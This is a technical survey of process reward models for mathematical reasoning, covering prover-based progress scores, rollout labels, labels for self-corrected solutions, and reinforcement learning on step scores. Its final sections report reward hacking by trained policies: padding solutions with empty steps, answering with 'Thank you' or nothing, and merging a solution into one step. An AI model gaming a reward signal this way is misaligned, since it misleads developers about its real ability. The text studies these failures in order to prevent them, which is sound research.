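*Rewarding Progress* keeps the forecasts but scores each step by how much it changes them, under a separate policy called the prover. The score for a step combines its action value under the policy in training, $\pi$, with its advantage under the prover, $\mu$:

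$$Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) + \alpha A^\mu(s_t,a_t)$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the prover contributes to the score. If the prover is the policy itself, the score equals $(1+\alpha)Q^\pi - \alpha V^\pi$. Since $V^\pi$ is the same for every action at a given point, training would favour the same steps as the outcome reward alone.

A very strong prover is little better, because it succeeds whether or not the latest step was sensible. Nearly every advantage is therefore zero. In one experiment, training on a strong prover's action values produced a policy that only rephrased the question. A very weak prover fails wherever it starts, so its advantages are also close to zero, and the useful provers are those of intermediate strength.

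One way to strengthen a policy gradually is to give it $k$ attempts and keep a correct one if there is one. This changes its success rate from $q$ to $1-(1-q)^k$. The table gives the resulting difference in success rate between a better and a worse step.

| Attempts by the prover | Hard problem: 0.10 against 0.02 | Easier problem: 0.60 against 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
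| 32 | 0.49 | 0.00001 |

With 32 attempts, the prover clearly separates the steps on the hard problem but barely separates them on the easier one. With four attempts, it gives a usable difference on both. In the paper's search experiments with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, four attempts also worked better than two or 32.

A prover can be weaker than the policy it helps. For a 27-billion-parameter policy, a 9-billion-parameter prover gave better search results than a 27-billion-parameter one. But a weak prover can also undervalue good steps. For example, the agent that ignores the output of its diagnostic test gives the test no credit. The paper's theorem, which assumes exact values, guarantees an improvement that grows with the spread of the prover's advantages across the policy's possible steps and shrinks if the prover ranks those steps in a conflicting order.

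Agreement matters because each step gets credit only for its own progress. If the learner also credited a step with the prover's later advantages, the intermediate likelihoods would cancel, as they did for the programmer agent, and the prover would add nothing to the outcome reward. In the earlier left-or-right problem, the reference policy's advantages favoured the wrong side at the first step, so such a prover would push the learner toward that side.

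Beam search with the combined score was 8 to 10% more accurate on MATH than choosing among complete solutions with an ORM, but the two methods differ in both search and score. The paper also reports that, with a 9-billion-parameter policy, beam search was about eight times as efficient when the prover was added as when it used the policy's own action values.

In reinforcement learning, the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models finished more than 7% ahead of models trained on outcome rewards alone and learned from about a sixth as many samples. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked better for both. It soon became weaker than the policy being trained, but its scores still helped. A likely reason is that the combined score, unlike an outcome reward, can reward a useful step in a failed attempt.

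### Ranking the steps of a solution

Li and Li (2024) try to connect correctness and likelihood of success with a theorem in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*. They assume an ideal policy that is much more likely to follow a correct prefix with a correct step than with a wrong one, and that reaches the right answer more often from a correct prefix than from a wrong one. Under these assumptions, the likelihood of success rises with each correct step and falls with each wrong one.

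To see why, compare two correct steps in the same solution. Let $p_c$ be the likelihood of success after the later one, $p_w$ the likelihood if the solution had gone wrong by that point, and $e$ the probability of going wrong in between. After the earlier step, the likelihood is

$$(1-e)\,p_c + e\,p_w = p_c - e\,(p_c - p_w)$$

which is below $p_c$. Each correct step raises the likelihood by removing a chance of error. If three steps remain, each is correct with probability 0.9 and any error is fatal, the likelihood goes from 0.73 to 0.81, 0.9 and 1. A correct step that the policy was certain to get right adds nothing.

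Li and Li train their PRM to rank steps in this order, with a wide margin between correct and wrong steps, instead of classifying each step separately. To check the assumptions, they used Llama-3.1-70B in place of the ideal policy and sampled 32 rollouts from each step of 256 solutions. The estimated success rate was generally above 0.5 after correct steps and below 0.15 after wrong ones.

The theorem does not account for a correct step that does not lead to a solution. An ideal policy could ignore such a step, but a real one may follow it and get stuck. A step in which a model corrects its own earlier mistake is also hard to place in an order that separates correct steps from wrong ones, and other researchers relabel such steps. Li and Li also trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, which count a step as correct if a small completer succeeded at least once in eight attempts, so errors in those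 labels carry over to the ranking.

Their most prominent result is on MATH-500, where the PRMs chose among 128 solutions by Llama-3-70B. Accuracy was 39.8% with the step-by-step classifier and 51.4% with the ranking model. Part of this gap arose because the classifier got worse as the number of solutions grew. With only eight solutions, the classifier reached 43.6% and the ranking model 47.6%. When two other models wrote the solutions, the ranking model's gain at 128 solutions was at most 2 to 3 points, and with the margin setting that had produced the 51.4%, it scored slightly below the classifier.

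### Correctness and prospects as two scores

Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, instead estimate the two quantities separately. Their model, BiRM, has one output for the correctness of the steps so far, which it learned from a language model's step labels, and another for the likelihood of success, which it learned from rollouts. The final score adds them:

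$$f(s_t) = g(s_t) + \beta\,h(s_t)$$

Here $g$ is the correctness score, $h$ is the forecast and $\beta$ is a weight. The idea comes from A*, a path-finding algorithm that adds the distance travelled so far to an estimate of the distance remaining.

Chen, He and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on PRMBench, a benchmark of step errors. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, a language model inserts these errors and people verify them. The correctness model was better at detecting errors near the start of a solution, and the forecasting model was better near the end. The forecasting model may have done worse on early errors because the completer still has time to repair them, so the likelihood of success barely falls. BiRM did better than both at every stage.

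BiRM also chose better answers than the correctness model. Given 512 solutions per MATH-500 problem from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it chose a correct answer for 63.4% of the problems, against 58.4% for the correctness model. Rollouts account for only part of the gain, because BiRM still reached 61.1% when the researchers replaced the rollout label at every step with the solution's final outcome.

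Adding the two scores loses information. If $\beta = 1$, a step that is probably sound but unlikely to lead to a right answer (0.9 and 0.3) gets the same total as one that is probably wrong but easy to repair (0.3 and 0.9). This may be acceptable in a search for right answers, but a person checking the reasoning would need to see both scores.

### How reliable is the forecast?

The estimates are also noisy. If 12 of 16 rollouts succeed, the estimated success rate is 0.75, but the true rate could be 0.6 or 0.85. Exactly 12 successes would occur 23% of the time at a true rate of 0.75, 10% of the time at 0.6, and 13% of the time at 0.85. Developers with a limited budget must choose between running more rollouts per step and scoring more solutions. *Rewarding Progress* found that scoring more solutions was better when the budget was small, and reducing noise with more rollouts per step was better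 when it was large.

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* presents a PRM, BetaPRM, that estimates its own uncertainty. For each prefix, it predicts a mean success rate $m$ and a concentration $\kappa$, which together define a range of plausible true rates $q$:

$$q \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(m\kappa,\,(1-m)\kappa\big), \qquad K \sim \mathrm{Binomial}(N,q)$$

Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the observed count $K$, so the model doesn't have to match the fraction $K/N$ exactly. The standard deviation of $q$ is $\sqrt{m(1-m)/(\kappa+1)}$, where $m$ is the mean. Two steps can therefore have the same mean score of 0.75, but a step with $\kappa = 47$ deserves much more trust than one with $\kappa = 3$, because its standard deviation is 0.06 instead of 0.22.

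The tests used mathematics problems with images, and each method chose from 16 solutions per problem. Selection by average score, with a penalty for uncertain steps, beat a standard PRM by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points on average, depending on the underlying model. The two PRMs differed in both training and selection rule, so it is unclear how much the reliability estimate contributed. The researchers also used this estimate to save computation. Their procedure stops once the low estimate of the leading solution's score exceeds the high estimate for every other solution. Until then, it rewrites a strong alternative from a doubtful step onwards. The procedure used up to a third fewer tokens than always sampling 16 solutions and was somewhat more accurate.

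BetaPRM's reliability estimate applies only to its prediction of how often the completer will reach the right answer. If the completer repairs a mistake three times out of four, BetaPRM can correctly predict 0.75 with high confidence even though the step is wrong.

### Is the step right, or does it help?

Consider three steps and the completer's likelihood of success before and after each.

| Score | Sound step in a very hard problem (0.08 to 0.10) | Wrong step, usually repaired (0.90 to 0.75) | Restating the question (0.50 to 0.50) |
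|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | right | wrong | right |
| Likelihood of success | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Change in likelihood | +0.02 | −0.15 | 0 |

Ranking by likelihood puts the wrong step first, mainly because it belongs to the easiest problem. Ranking by the change in likelihood puts it last, which agrees with the correctness label. But a stronger completer that always repaired the mistake would give it a change of zero, and a sound step towards a dead end would get a negative change. Progress measures how much a step helps a particular solver, so it matches correctness only when sound steps raise that solver's chance of success and mistakes lower it.

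Human labels, careful model judges and the Qwen team's filtered labels are better for judging whether a step is correct. Rollout fractions, progress under a prover and BetaPRM's forecasts estimate whether a step helps, which always depends on which model finishes the solution. Li and Li's ranking treats correctness and helpfulness as the same thing, which is reasonable where their assumptions hold. BiRM scores the two separately but then adds them into a single score.

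When a search will end in a checkable answer, the relevant measure of a step is how much it helps reach the correct answer. A promising approach may then be worth following even if it includes a mistake that later steps can repair. But a student who wants to learn from the solution, or an engineer who will reuse one of its intermediate results, needs to know which steps are right.

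## Reasoning that makes a mistake and then corrects it

If a model never goes back to correct its mistakes, someone grading its solution step by step can stop at the first one. Language models in 2022 and 2023 usually didn't go back, and PRM800K's labellers stopped at the first mistake. Since OpenAI's o1 appeared in 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length. These models try an approach, reject it and start again, so a successful solution can contain a wrong step.

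In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) counted words such as "rethink" and "reconsider" in long model-written solutions. Solutions averaged 2.5 such words on the school problems of GSM8K and 12 on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. They also tested three existing PRMs on two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. The first set had no mistakes in any step, and the second had mistakes that the model later corrected. The Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM classified 98% of the first set and 88% of the second as correct. The figures were 93% and 59% for a PRM from the company Skywork, and 79% and 27% for one from the Math-Shepherd project.

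Here is a short solution of this kind. The problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 2 or 5.

1. Fifty of the numbers are divisible by 2, and twenty are divisible by 5.
2. The total is 50 + 20 = 70.
3. But 10 is divisible by both, so step 2 counted some numbers twice.
4. Ten numbers are divisible by both, so the total is 50 + 20 − 10 = 60.
5. The answer is 60.

Step 2 is wrong, step 3 finds the mistake and step 4 repairs it. Researchers use incompatible conventions for labelling steps 3 to 5.

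### When an error spoils everything after it

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, label prefixes instead of single steps. (They are a different group from Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, who proved the theorem on total rewards.) Let $y_t$ be 1 if the solution up to step $t$ contains an error, and 0 otherwise. Adding more text cannot remove an earlier error from the prefix, so

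$$y_{t+1} \ge y_t, \qquad y_{\text{solution}} = \max(y_1, \ldots, y_T)$$

In the counting problem, the five prefixes get the labels 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, and the solution as a whole counts as flawed.

This definition allows a PRM to learn from final answers alone. If a right answer means that no prefix contains an error, and a wrong answer means that at least one does, the PRM can estimate an error probability $p_t$ for each prefix and combine these into one prediction about the answer. The obvious way to combine them is to take the largest. When Jia, Fang and colleagues tried this, the PRM gave useful estimates only for the last prefix, since the complete solution is all it needs to predict the outcome. They therefore used a weighted average:

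$$\hat p = \sum_t w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

Prefixes that look more likely to contain an error get more weight, but every prefix gets some. The result is close to the maximum when $\alpha$ is small and close to the plain average when $\alpha$ is large. For four prefixes with estimates of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the result is 0.89 when $\alpha$ is 0.2 and 0.65 when $\alpha$ is 1.

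They prove that, for a small enough $\alpha$, the true labels are the unique best fit to the outcomes. The proof assumes that sound prefixes in wrong solutions also occur often enough in correct ones. The assumption fails for sound prefixes in problems the model never solves, which rollouts also mislabel.

Jia, Fang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on the Math-Shepherd solutions without the step labels. Its average F1 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step, was 40.2. Trained on the same solutions, a PRM using Li and Li's ranking method scored 38.1 and one using ordinary rollout labels scored 27.8, although the ranking method did better than the first PRM on the two hardest of the four problem sets. In a separate experiment, Jia, Fang and colleagues trained a smaller PRM on PRM800K solutions, each labelled only by whether people had found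 an error anywhere in it. This PRM scored 64.3, close to the score of the same model trained on every step label. This suggests that much of the difficulty in the main experiment came from judging solutions by their final answers instead of by whether their reasoning was sound.

That substitution fails on the counting problem. The last four of its five prefixes contain an error by definition. But because the final answer is right, training treats all five as free of errors and lowers the estimated error probability even after step 2. To test the effect of such wrong labels, Jia, Fang and colleagues replaced a fifth of the correct PRM800K solutions with flawed ones still labelled correct. Average F1 fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. A model that habitually tries and rejects approaches could produce a much larger share of mislabelled solutions.

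Their main argument explicitly covers only reasoning without self-correction. For other reasoning, they sketch an untested extension in which the PRM would ignore whatever the solver had retracted and score only the remaining derivation. Step 4 would then replace 70 with 60, and the estimated error probability would fall. The solution could recover, but deleting a failed attempt would also remove anything the solver had learned from it.

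### Labels that recognise recovery

Yang and colleagues label individual steps and use two rules for what follows a mistake. Under "error propagation", a step gets 0 if it builds on the mistake without correcting it or offering a new approach. Under "error cessation", a step gets 1 if it corrects the mistake or begins a new, error-free approach. The final step gets 1 only if it gives the right answer.

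They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write long solutions in clearly separated steps, then gave o1 the right answers and had it label the steps by these rules. Human checkers accepted 96.3% of o1's labels and the reasons given for them, compared with only 66.8% of GPT-4o's. The full collection has 1.7 million labelled samples.

One of the solutions compares the average speeds of five runners. At step 5, the model divides 4 by 2.5 and gets 0.625 instead of 1.6. In the next two steps, it ranks the runners using this figure, and both steps score 0. In step 8, the model sets out to recheck the calculations but repeats the wrong figure and declares everything correct, so this step also scores 0. In step 9, it rechecks again, finds the mistake and corrects the ranking. This step scores 1, as do the two after it. A scorer that only rewarded signs of reflection would have given steps 8 and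 9 the same score.

On a test set of labelled steps, the PRM trained on these labels had an F1 of 82.8%, compared with 76.8% for the best existing PRM. The comparison favours the new PRM, because o1 and human annotators labelled the test set by the same rules as its training data. The Qwen team's PRM accepted 97% of the correct steps, but 37% of the steps it accepted were wrong. By contrast, the Math-Shepherd PRM accepted only 38% of the correct steps, which is closer to what one would expect from a scorer that treats a solution as spoiled after a mistake.

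The new PRM also chose better solutions, picking a right answer from 64 candidates for 81.6% of the MATH-500 problems, against 77.8% for the best of the others. But this is weak evidence about the effect of the labels after a mistake. Yang and colleagues tested those directly by training one PRM on a set of labelled solutions and another on the same solutions with every label after the first mistake removed. With 64 candidates, the PRM trained on all the labels scored 79.2% on MATH-500 and the other scored 78.0%, a difference of six problems. On AIME 2024, the first picked seven right answers out of 30 and the second picked six.

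When the researchers added more solutions to make up for the missing labels, the PRM with shortened labels also reached 79.2% on MATH-500, but it solved only five AIME problems. So on MATH-500, labelling past the first mistake seems to help because each solution yields more training data. This test couldn't show much more, because it ranks each solution only by the score of its last step, and the label for that step depends on whether the final answer is right, regardless of earlier mistakes.

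### The five steps under three labels

Suppose a completer solves the counting problem in 80% of attempts, both at the start and after step 1. Once the solution contains the wrong total of 70, its success rate falls to 40% because it corrects the mistake only some of the time. The rate rises to 90% after step 3, where the double counting is identified, and to 100% after step 4.

| Step | First-error label | Rollout value | Change in value | Recovery-aware label |
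|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Count each group | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| 2. Add the groups: 70 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3. Notice the double counting | 0 | 0.9 | +0.5 | 1 |
| 4. Correct the total: 60 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.1 | 1 |
| 5. State the answer | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |

The first-error column extends the 0 to every step after the mistake, as the weakest-link definition does.

At step 2, both correctness labels are 0, but the completer still succeeds in two rollouts out of five. With eight rollouts, the hard label would be 1 about 98% of the time. At step 3, only the first-error label is 0, even though this step raises the likelihood of success more than any other. The completer is even more likely to succeed after step 3 than before the mistake, when it might still have made the same mistake itself. This gain comes from the check, since the mistake alone lowered the likelihood by 0.4.

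The recovery-aware label for step 3 is less certain than it looks in the table. In the runners example, one step both found and corrected the mistake. Here step 3 only finds it, so a judge who applied Yang and colleagues' rules literally could give it 0. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem by treating solution steps, error-detection steps and fixed steps as separate types. Step 3 would then be an error-detection step, and step 4 would be a fixed step that replaces step 2.

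Recovery-aware labels also don't guarantee that the whole solution gets a good score. If the solution's score is the lowest of its step scores, or their product, both recovery-aware and first-error labels give 0 because step 2 is still wrong. If the solution's score is that of its last step, recovery-aware labels give 1 and first-error labels give 0. A developer who wants to accept repaired solutions therefore has to change the rule for combining scores as well as the labels.

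Another compromise is to look for the first mistake only when the answer is wrong. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes an earlier scheme that gives every solution with a right answer a reward of 1, and every solution with a wrong answer a reward based on the share of its steps that came before the first mistake. The repaired solution is then not penalized under the first-error rule, but it gets the same reward as one that never went wrong.

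### Rollouts that succeed by undoing a step

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, keep the rollouts but change which ones count as successes. When a rollout reaches the right answer, a language model checks whether the rollout got there by explicitly revising the step under test. If so, the rollout counts as a failure for that step.

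In the counting problem, any rollout from step 2 that reaches 60 has to abandon the total of 70. If the judge detects every such revision, step 2 gets a hard label of 0. Rollouts from step 3 also have to replace the 70, but this revises step 2, not step 3, so their successes still count for step 3. The five hard labels would then be 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, the same as the recovery-aware labels.

Xie and colleagues compared their labels with the human ones in PRM800K. When a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter Qwen model generated the rollouts, the F1 of the hard labels rose from 0.521 to 0.685. With six other models, the gains ranged from about 3 to 14 percentage points. The researchers then trained PRMs on about a million steps.

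| Training labels | Average F1 on ProcessBench | Right answers, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rollouts | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| Successes by revision counted as failures | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| The same, with further relabelling | 57.4 | 75.9% |

The further relabelling is mainly meant to correct the labels of sound steps whose rollouts all failed. When the trained PRM's score differs from a label by more than a set threshold, the score replaces the label, and training starts again. Both stages made the PRM much better at finding mistakes. For choosing answers, however, the final PRM only matched a majority vote, which scored 75.8%.

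The hard label makes the first stage sensitive to the judge's errors. If six of eight rollouts repair a wrong step and the judge detects each repair with probability 0.9, it detects all six only about 53% of the time, and a single missed repair leaves the step with a label of 1. A soft label would be less sensitive, because one missed repair would raise it only to 1/8. The judge also looks only for explicit revisions, so a rollout that ignores the wrong step without saying so still counts in the step's favour.

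The relabelling may remove an error, but it may also discard information. Xie and colleagues argue that a step's correctness is a property of the reasoning and should not depend on which model finishes the solution. This argument holds for correctness, and rollouts do vary a good deal. When Yang and colleagues labelled the same solutions with two completers, the two agreed on only 79% of the steps, and they agreed less often on longer solutions. Counting repairs as failures removes one cause of this variation, because a strong completer can no longer make a wrong step look right by repairing it.

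If the label is supposed to measure usefulness, however, the ordinary rollout label was already accurate. Counting corrections as failures means that a promising prefix with an easily corrected mistake scores near 0, so a search for right answers would abandon it.

The new label measures how often the model succeeds without undoing the step. This is close to Uesato and colleagues' rule for major mistakes, and it too can penalise true statements. Under the judge's instructions, a step is incorrect if the rollout later corrects a "misleading direction" that began there. A valid line of reasoning that leads nowhere could therefore get the same label as a false calculation.

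### Slips, failed attempts and successful checks

The figure of 0.625 for the runner's speed was a mistake that gave the model no useful information. A failed attempt can be more useful, as when the model in Lightman and colleagues' remainder problem ruled out a candidate without introducing an error. In a third case, a check finds an existing mistake and gives the solver a reason to change its approach.

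In principle, ruling out an approach raises the chance of success. Suppose exactly one of three approaches works, and the solver tries just one of the remaining approaches, chosen at random. The probability of success is 1/3 at the start, 1/2 after one approach has failed, and 1 after two have failed. This assumes that the solver remembers which approaches failed and doesn't retry them.

Real models don't reliably benefit from their failed attempts. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) reports an experiment on partial solutions that contained a failed branch. The researchers had a model continue each one eight times with the failed branch, and again without it. Removing the branch raised accuracy by roughly 8–14% in both models they tested, probably because a long failed branch influences what the model tries next, even after the model has backtracked. On average, then, a failed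 attempt lowered these models' chance of success, whatever it might have taught an ideal solver. This average includes both attempts that ruled something out and plain slips, so it can't show whether the useful attempts helped more than they hurt.

A model can also make a mistake by rejecting an approach. *ARBOR* (2026) distinguishes abandoned branches from unsupported deductions in long solutions and measures the harm each does. One measure for an abandoned branch is the share of the solution's tokens that the model spends elsewhere before returning to it. Every statement in this detour may be true, so first-error and recovery-aware labels might not penalise it, though a fall in rollout value might reveal it.

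Checks need the same care. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models often fail to recognise their own mistakes and that self-correction can lower results on harder benchmarks. In Yang and colleagues' data, o1 labelled the runner solution's failed recheck differently from its successful one, but it had the right answer when it did so. Their PRM has to judge without the answer, and its overall F1 doesn't show how well it separates failed checks from successful ones.

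Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, address the related problem of steps that look right but aren't. On PRMBench, the benchmark of inserted step errors, the Qwen team's PRM accepted 69.3% of the wrong steps. One cause may be that most step labels in PRM800K are positive. Their method, PRISM, trains the PRM on pairs of next steps after the same prefix, one right and one wrong, to score the right one higher. To get more pairs without more human labelling, they also use a later step from the same solution as the wrong next step after an earlier prefix. In a solution to a quadratic equation, for example, the final root is true but comes too early if the working before it is missing.

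PRISM reduced the share of wrong steps accepted to 47.1%, while the share of right steps rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. The results on ProcessBench were mixed, with F1 rising slightly on GSM8K and falling from 66.7 to 64.8 on OlympiadBench. Agrawal and colleagues consider the trade worthwhile and support this with a theorem about best-of-N selection. Suppose a scorer accepts or rejects whole solutions, a share $p$ of the solutions is right, and the scorer accepts every right solution and a share $a$ of the wrong ones. As the number of samples grows, the chance of choosing a right solution approaches

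$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,a}$$

If half the solutions are correct and the scorer accepts a fifth of the wrong ones, selection can reach at most 83% accuracy. If the scorer instead rejects some correct solutions but never accepts a wrong one, the limit is 100%, and selection only needs more samples to reach it.

The theorem's reassuring result about rejected right solutions applies only if the scorer accepts some right solutions. On a hard problem, every right solution the model writes may contain a mistake that the model later corrects. A scorer that rejects all corrected solutions then rejects every right solution, and more samples don't help. If it accepts even a small share of the wrong solutions, it will almost always choose one of them when there are many samples.

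PRISM's pairs train a scorer to recognise that the same step can be right in one place and wrong in another, which is necessary for recognising a repair. But Agrawal and colleagues report no separate test on solutions that correct themselves, and PRM800K has no labels for steps after a mistake. Using later steps as wrong continuations could also make the scorer worse at judging such solutions. In the counting problem, step 4 would be an excellent continuation of step 1, because it goes straight to 50 + 20 − 10 = 60. The method would label it as taken too early and train the scorer to give a higher score to a solution that makes the mistake first.

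## Training a language model directly on step scores

A PRM that makes some mistakes can still be useful for ranking. If a model writes eight solutions and the PRM picks one, the worst outcome is a bad solution that the model would have written anyway. Training on the scores is riskier because it changes what the model writes. Suppose one solution in 10,000 contains a trick that the PRM overrates. The trick will appear in a set of eight solutions for fewer than one in a thousand problems. But in training, the trick gets a high reward each time it appears, which makes it more likely. If every update made it 10% more frequent, it would appear in about half of all solutions after 90 updates.

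### How GRPO assigns credit

Step scores have to compete with training on outcomes alone, often by GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The programmer agent's credits were simply each reward minus the group's average. The full method also divides by the group's standard deviation, so attempt $i$ in a group of $G$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

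$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

Every token in an attempt still gets the same advantage. If one of eight attempts is right, each token in that attempt gets about +2.6, and each token in the other seven gets about −0.4. If four are right, the figures are +1 and −1.

The update then compares the new policy with the one that wrote the attempts. For each token, let $w$ be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. GRPO maximises the average over all tokens of

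$$\min\big(w\,\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(w,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)$$

where the clip function keeps $w$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, there is no further gain from a token in a successful attempt once it has become 20% more probable, or from a token in a failed attempt once it has become 20% less probable. This limits how far one batch of attempts can move the policy.

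In GRPO, if every attempt in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem. A policy that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 85% of groups. GRPO also averages over the tokens within each attempt before it averages over attempts, so each token in a wrong 4,000-token attempt gets a quarter of the penalty of each token in a wrong 1,000-token attempt. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) lists a bias towards longer responses among the method's known defects.

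Step scores could help with hard problems, because a failed attempt can still earn something for its good steps.

### Padding a solution with easy steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this on small models of that year in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with PPO, an older relative of GRPO that estimates the expected return with a second network instead of a group of attempts. Their PRM, like Math-Shepherd's, was trained on hard rollout labels. The reward was the sum of the step scores plus 5 for a right answer, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

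| Training reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 24.9% |
| Right answers only | 30.6% |
| Right answers and an ORM's score | 30.6% |
| Right answers and summed PRM scores | 11.2% |
| The same, with clipped scores | 30.3% |
| The same, with differences between scores | 30.7% |
| The same, with both changes | 31.4% |

The ORM made no difference, probably because it only estimates what the answer check already establishes. The summed PRM scores made the policy much worse than the original model after the first of five passes through the data. The policy had learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing, some of them a single word or an emoji. In a problem about the tenth term of a sequence, "Understand pattern" scored 0.98 and "Establish formula" scored 0.96. Meaningless steps near the end still scored between 0.12 and 0.20. Because every score was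 positive, each extra step added to the total, and six empty steps at 0.9 were worth more than a right answer. The total reached 146.

Two common remedies are to subtract a fixed penalty for each step and to divide the total score by the number of steps. Neither reliably removes the incentive to pad. With a penalty of 0.5, a padding step that scores 0.9 still adds 0.4 to the total. Averaging fails when padding steps score higher than the sound ones. If two sound steps score 0.8 each, adding ten padding steps at 0.9 raises the average to 0.88. Gao and colleagues added repeated and nonsensical steps to correct solutions and found that both remedies could still favour the padded versions.

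The first fix, clipping, subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.7, a step that scores 0.95 receives a reward of 0, and one that scores 0.3 receives −0.4. Padding therefore doesn't raise the total reward, but mistakes still lower it.

The second fix rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. It drops the last step's score, since the answer check covers that step. If the three steps before the last one score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, their rewards are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.8. Adding the rewards from any of these steps onwards gives that step's own score, because the later scores cancel. Each step therefore gets credit for its own score and for the final answer, but not for the scores of later steps. *Rewarding Progress* divides the credit in much the same way when it trains on progress under a prover policy.

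With both fixes, the policy solved 43 more of the 5,000 test problems than when it was rewarded only for right answers. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on other models with up to 7 billion parameters, and the combined method did better on nearly every measure. The experiments give strong evidence that the fixes prevent the damage, but only modest evidence that the remaining step scores are worth the extra effort.

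### Adding the scores or taking the lowest

When researchers use a PRM to rank finished solutions, they often score each solution by its lowest step score, whereas reinforcement learning normally adds the step scores up. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame this mismatch for much of the reward hacking, and their method, PURE, trains on the lowest step score instead.

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Minimum | Minimum, plus 1 for a right answer |
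|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, two steps | 0.8, 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Wrong last step | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sound, with ten padding steps | 0.8, 0.8, then 0.9 ten times | 10.6 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Mistake that a later step repairs | 0.9, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Summing the step scores ranks the wrong three-step solution above the sound two-step one, while taking the minimum ranks the sound one higher. Padding a solution with extra steps also cannot raise the minimum.

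Let $w$ now be the position of the lowest-scoring step in a solution of $n$ steps. PURE defines the return from step $t$ as

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t,\ldots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

In practice, PURE approximates this by changing the step rewards before the usual training code adds them up:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

Low scores get nearly all the weight when the temperature $T$ is small. At $T = 0.1$, the value used in the experiments, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 become about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.200, which add up to roughly the lowest original score.

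Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 problems from MATH. One version used only the PRM's scores as rewards, another rewarded only correct answers, and a third used the PRM's scores on every problem and also rewarded correct answers on a random tenth of them. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Training reward | Average over five mathematics benchmarks |
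|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 39.5% |
| Right answers on all problems | 48.3% |
| Lowest step score | 49.3% |
| Lowest step score, with right answers on a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |
| Summed step scores, with or without right answers | about 30% after 80 updates |

Training on the sum broke down after 25 updates. In one attempt, the first three steps outlined an approach and scored well, while the next six worked on a solution and contained mistakes. Summing made the opening steps more likely and the faulty solution steps less likely, so the policy learned to discuss problems without solving them. The web agent that filled in forms but never submitted them had failed in a similar way.

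Training on the minimum matched the accuracy of outcome-only training on MATH-500 in about 30% as many updates. Most of the jump to 53.3% comes from AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition questions on which the combined method solved 33 and outcome-only training solved 24. Without that set, the lead over outcome-only training shrinks from 5 percentage points to 0.6. The results for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B are more convincing. The combined method averaged 47.6%, against 43.8% for outcome-only training, and was ahead on four of the five benchmarks and tied on the other. It used answers to only about 800 problems, while outcome-only training used all 8,000.

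Even when training used the minimum step score, every policy that trained on the PRM alone eventually exploited the PRM. In the run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the step scores kept rising after 270 updates while the share of right answers fell sharply. The policy had begun to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. A PRM processes text from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening can't reflect the lack of a solution later. An attempt with no mathematics also has no mathematical mistake to lower the minimum. Rewarding right answers on a tenth of the problems prevented this, because an empty response never earns that reward.

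Policies can also exploit the baseline that training usually subtracts from the reward, such as the average reward of the other attempts. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted the baseline once per step, solutions with more steps lost more reward, so the policy learned to write the whole solution as one step. A PRM then has only one step to judge and works much like an ORM. The researchers removed this incentive by spreading the baseline over tokens instead and dividing by the maximum length.

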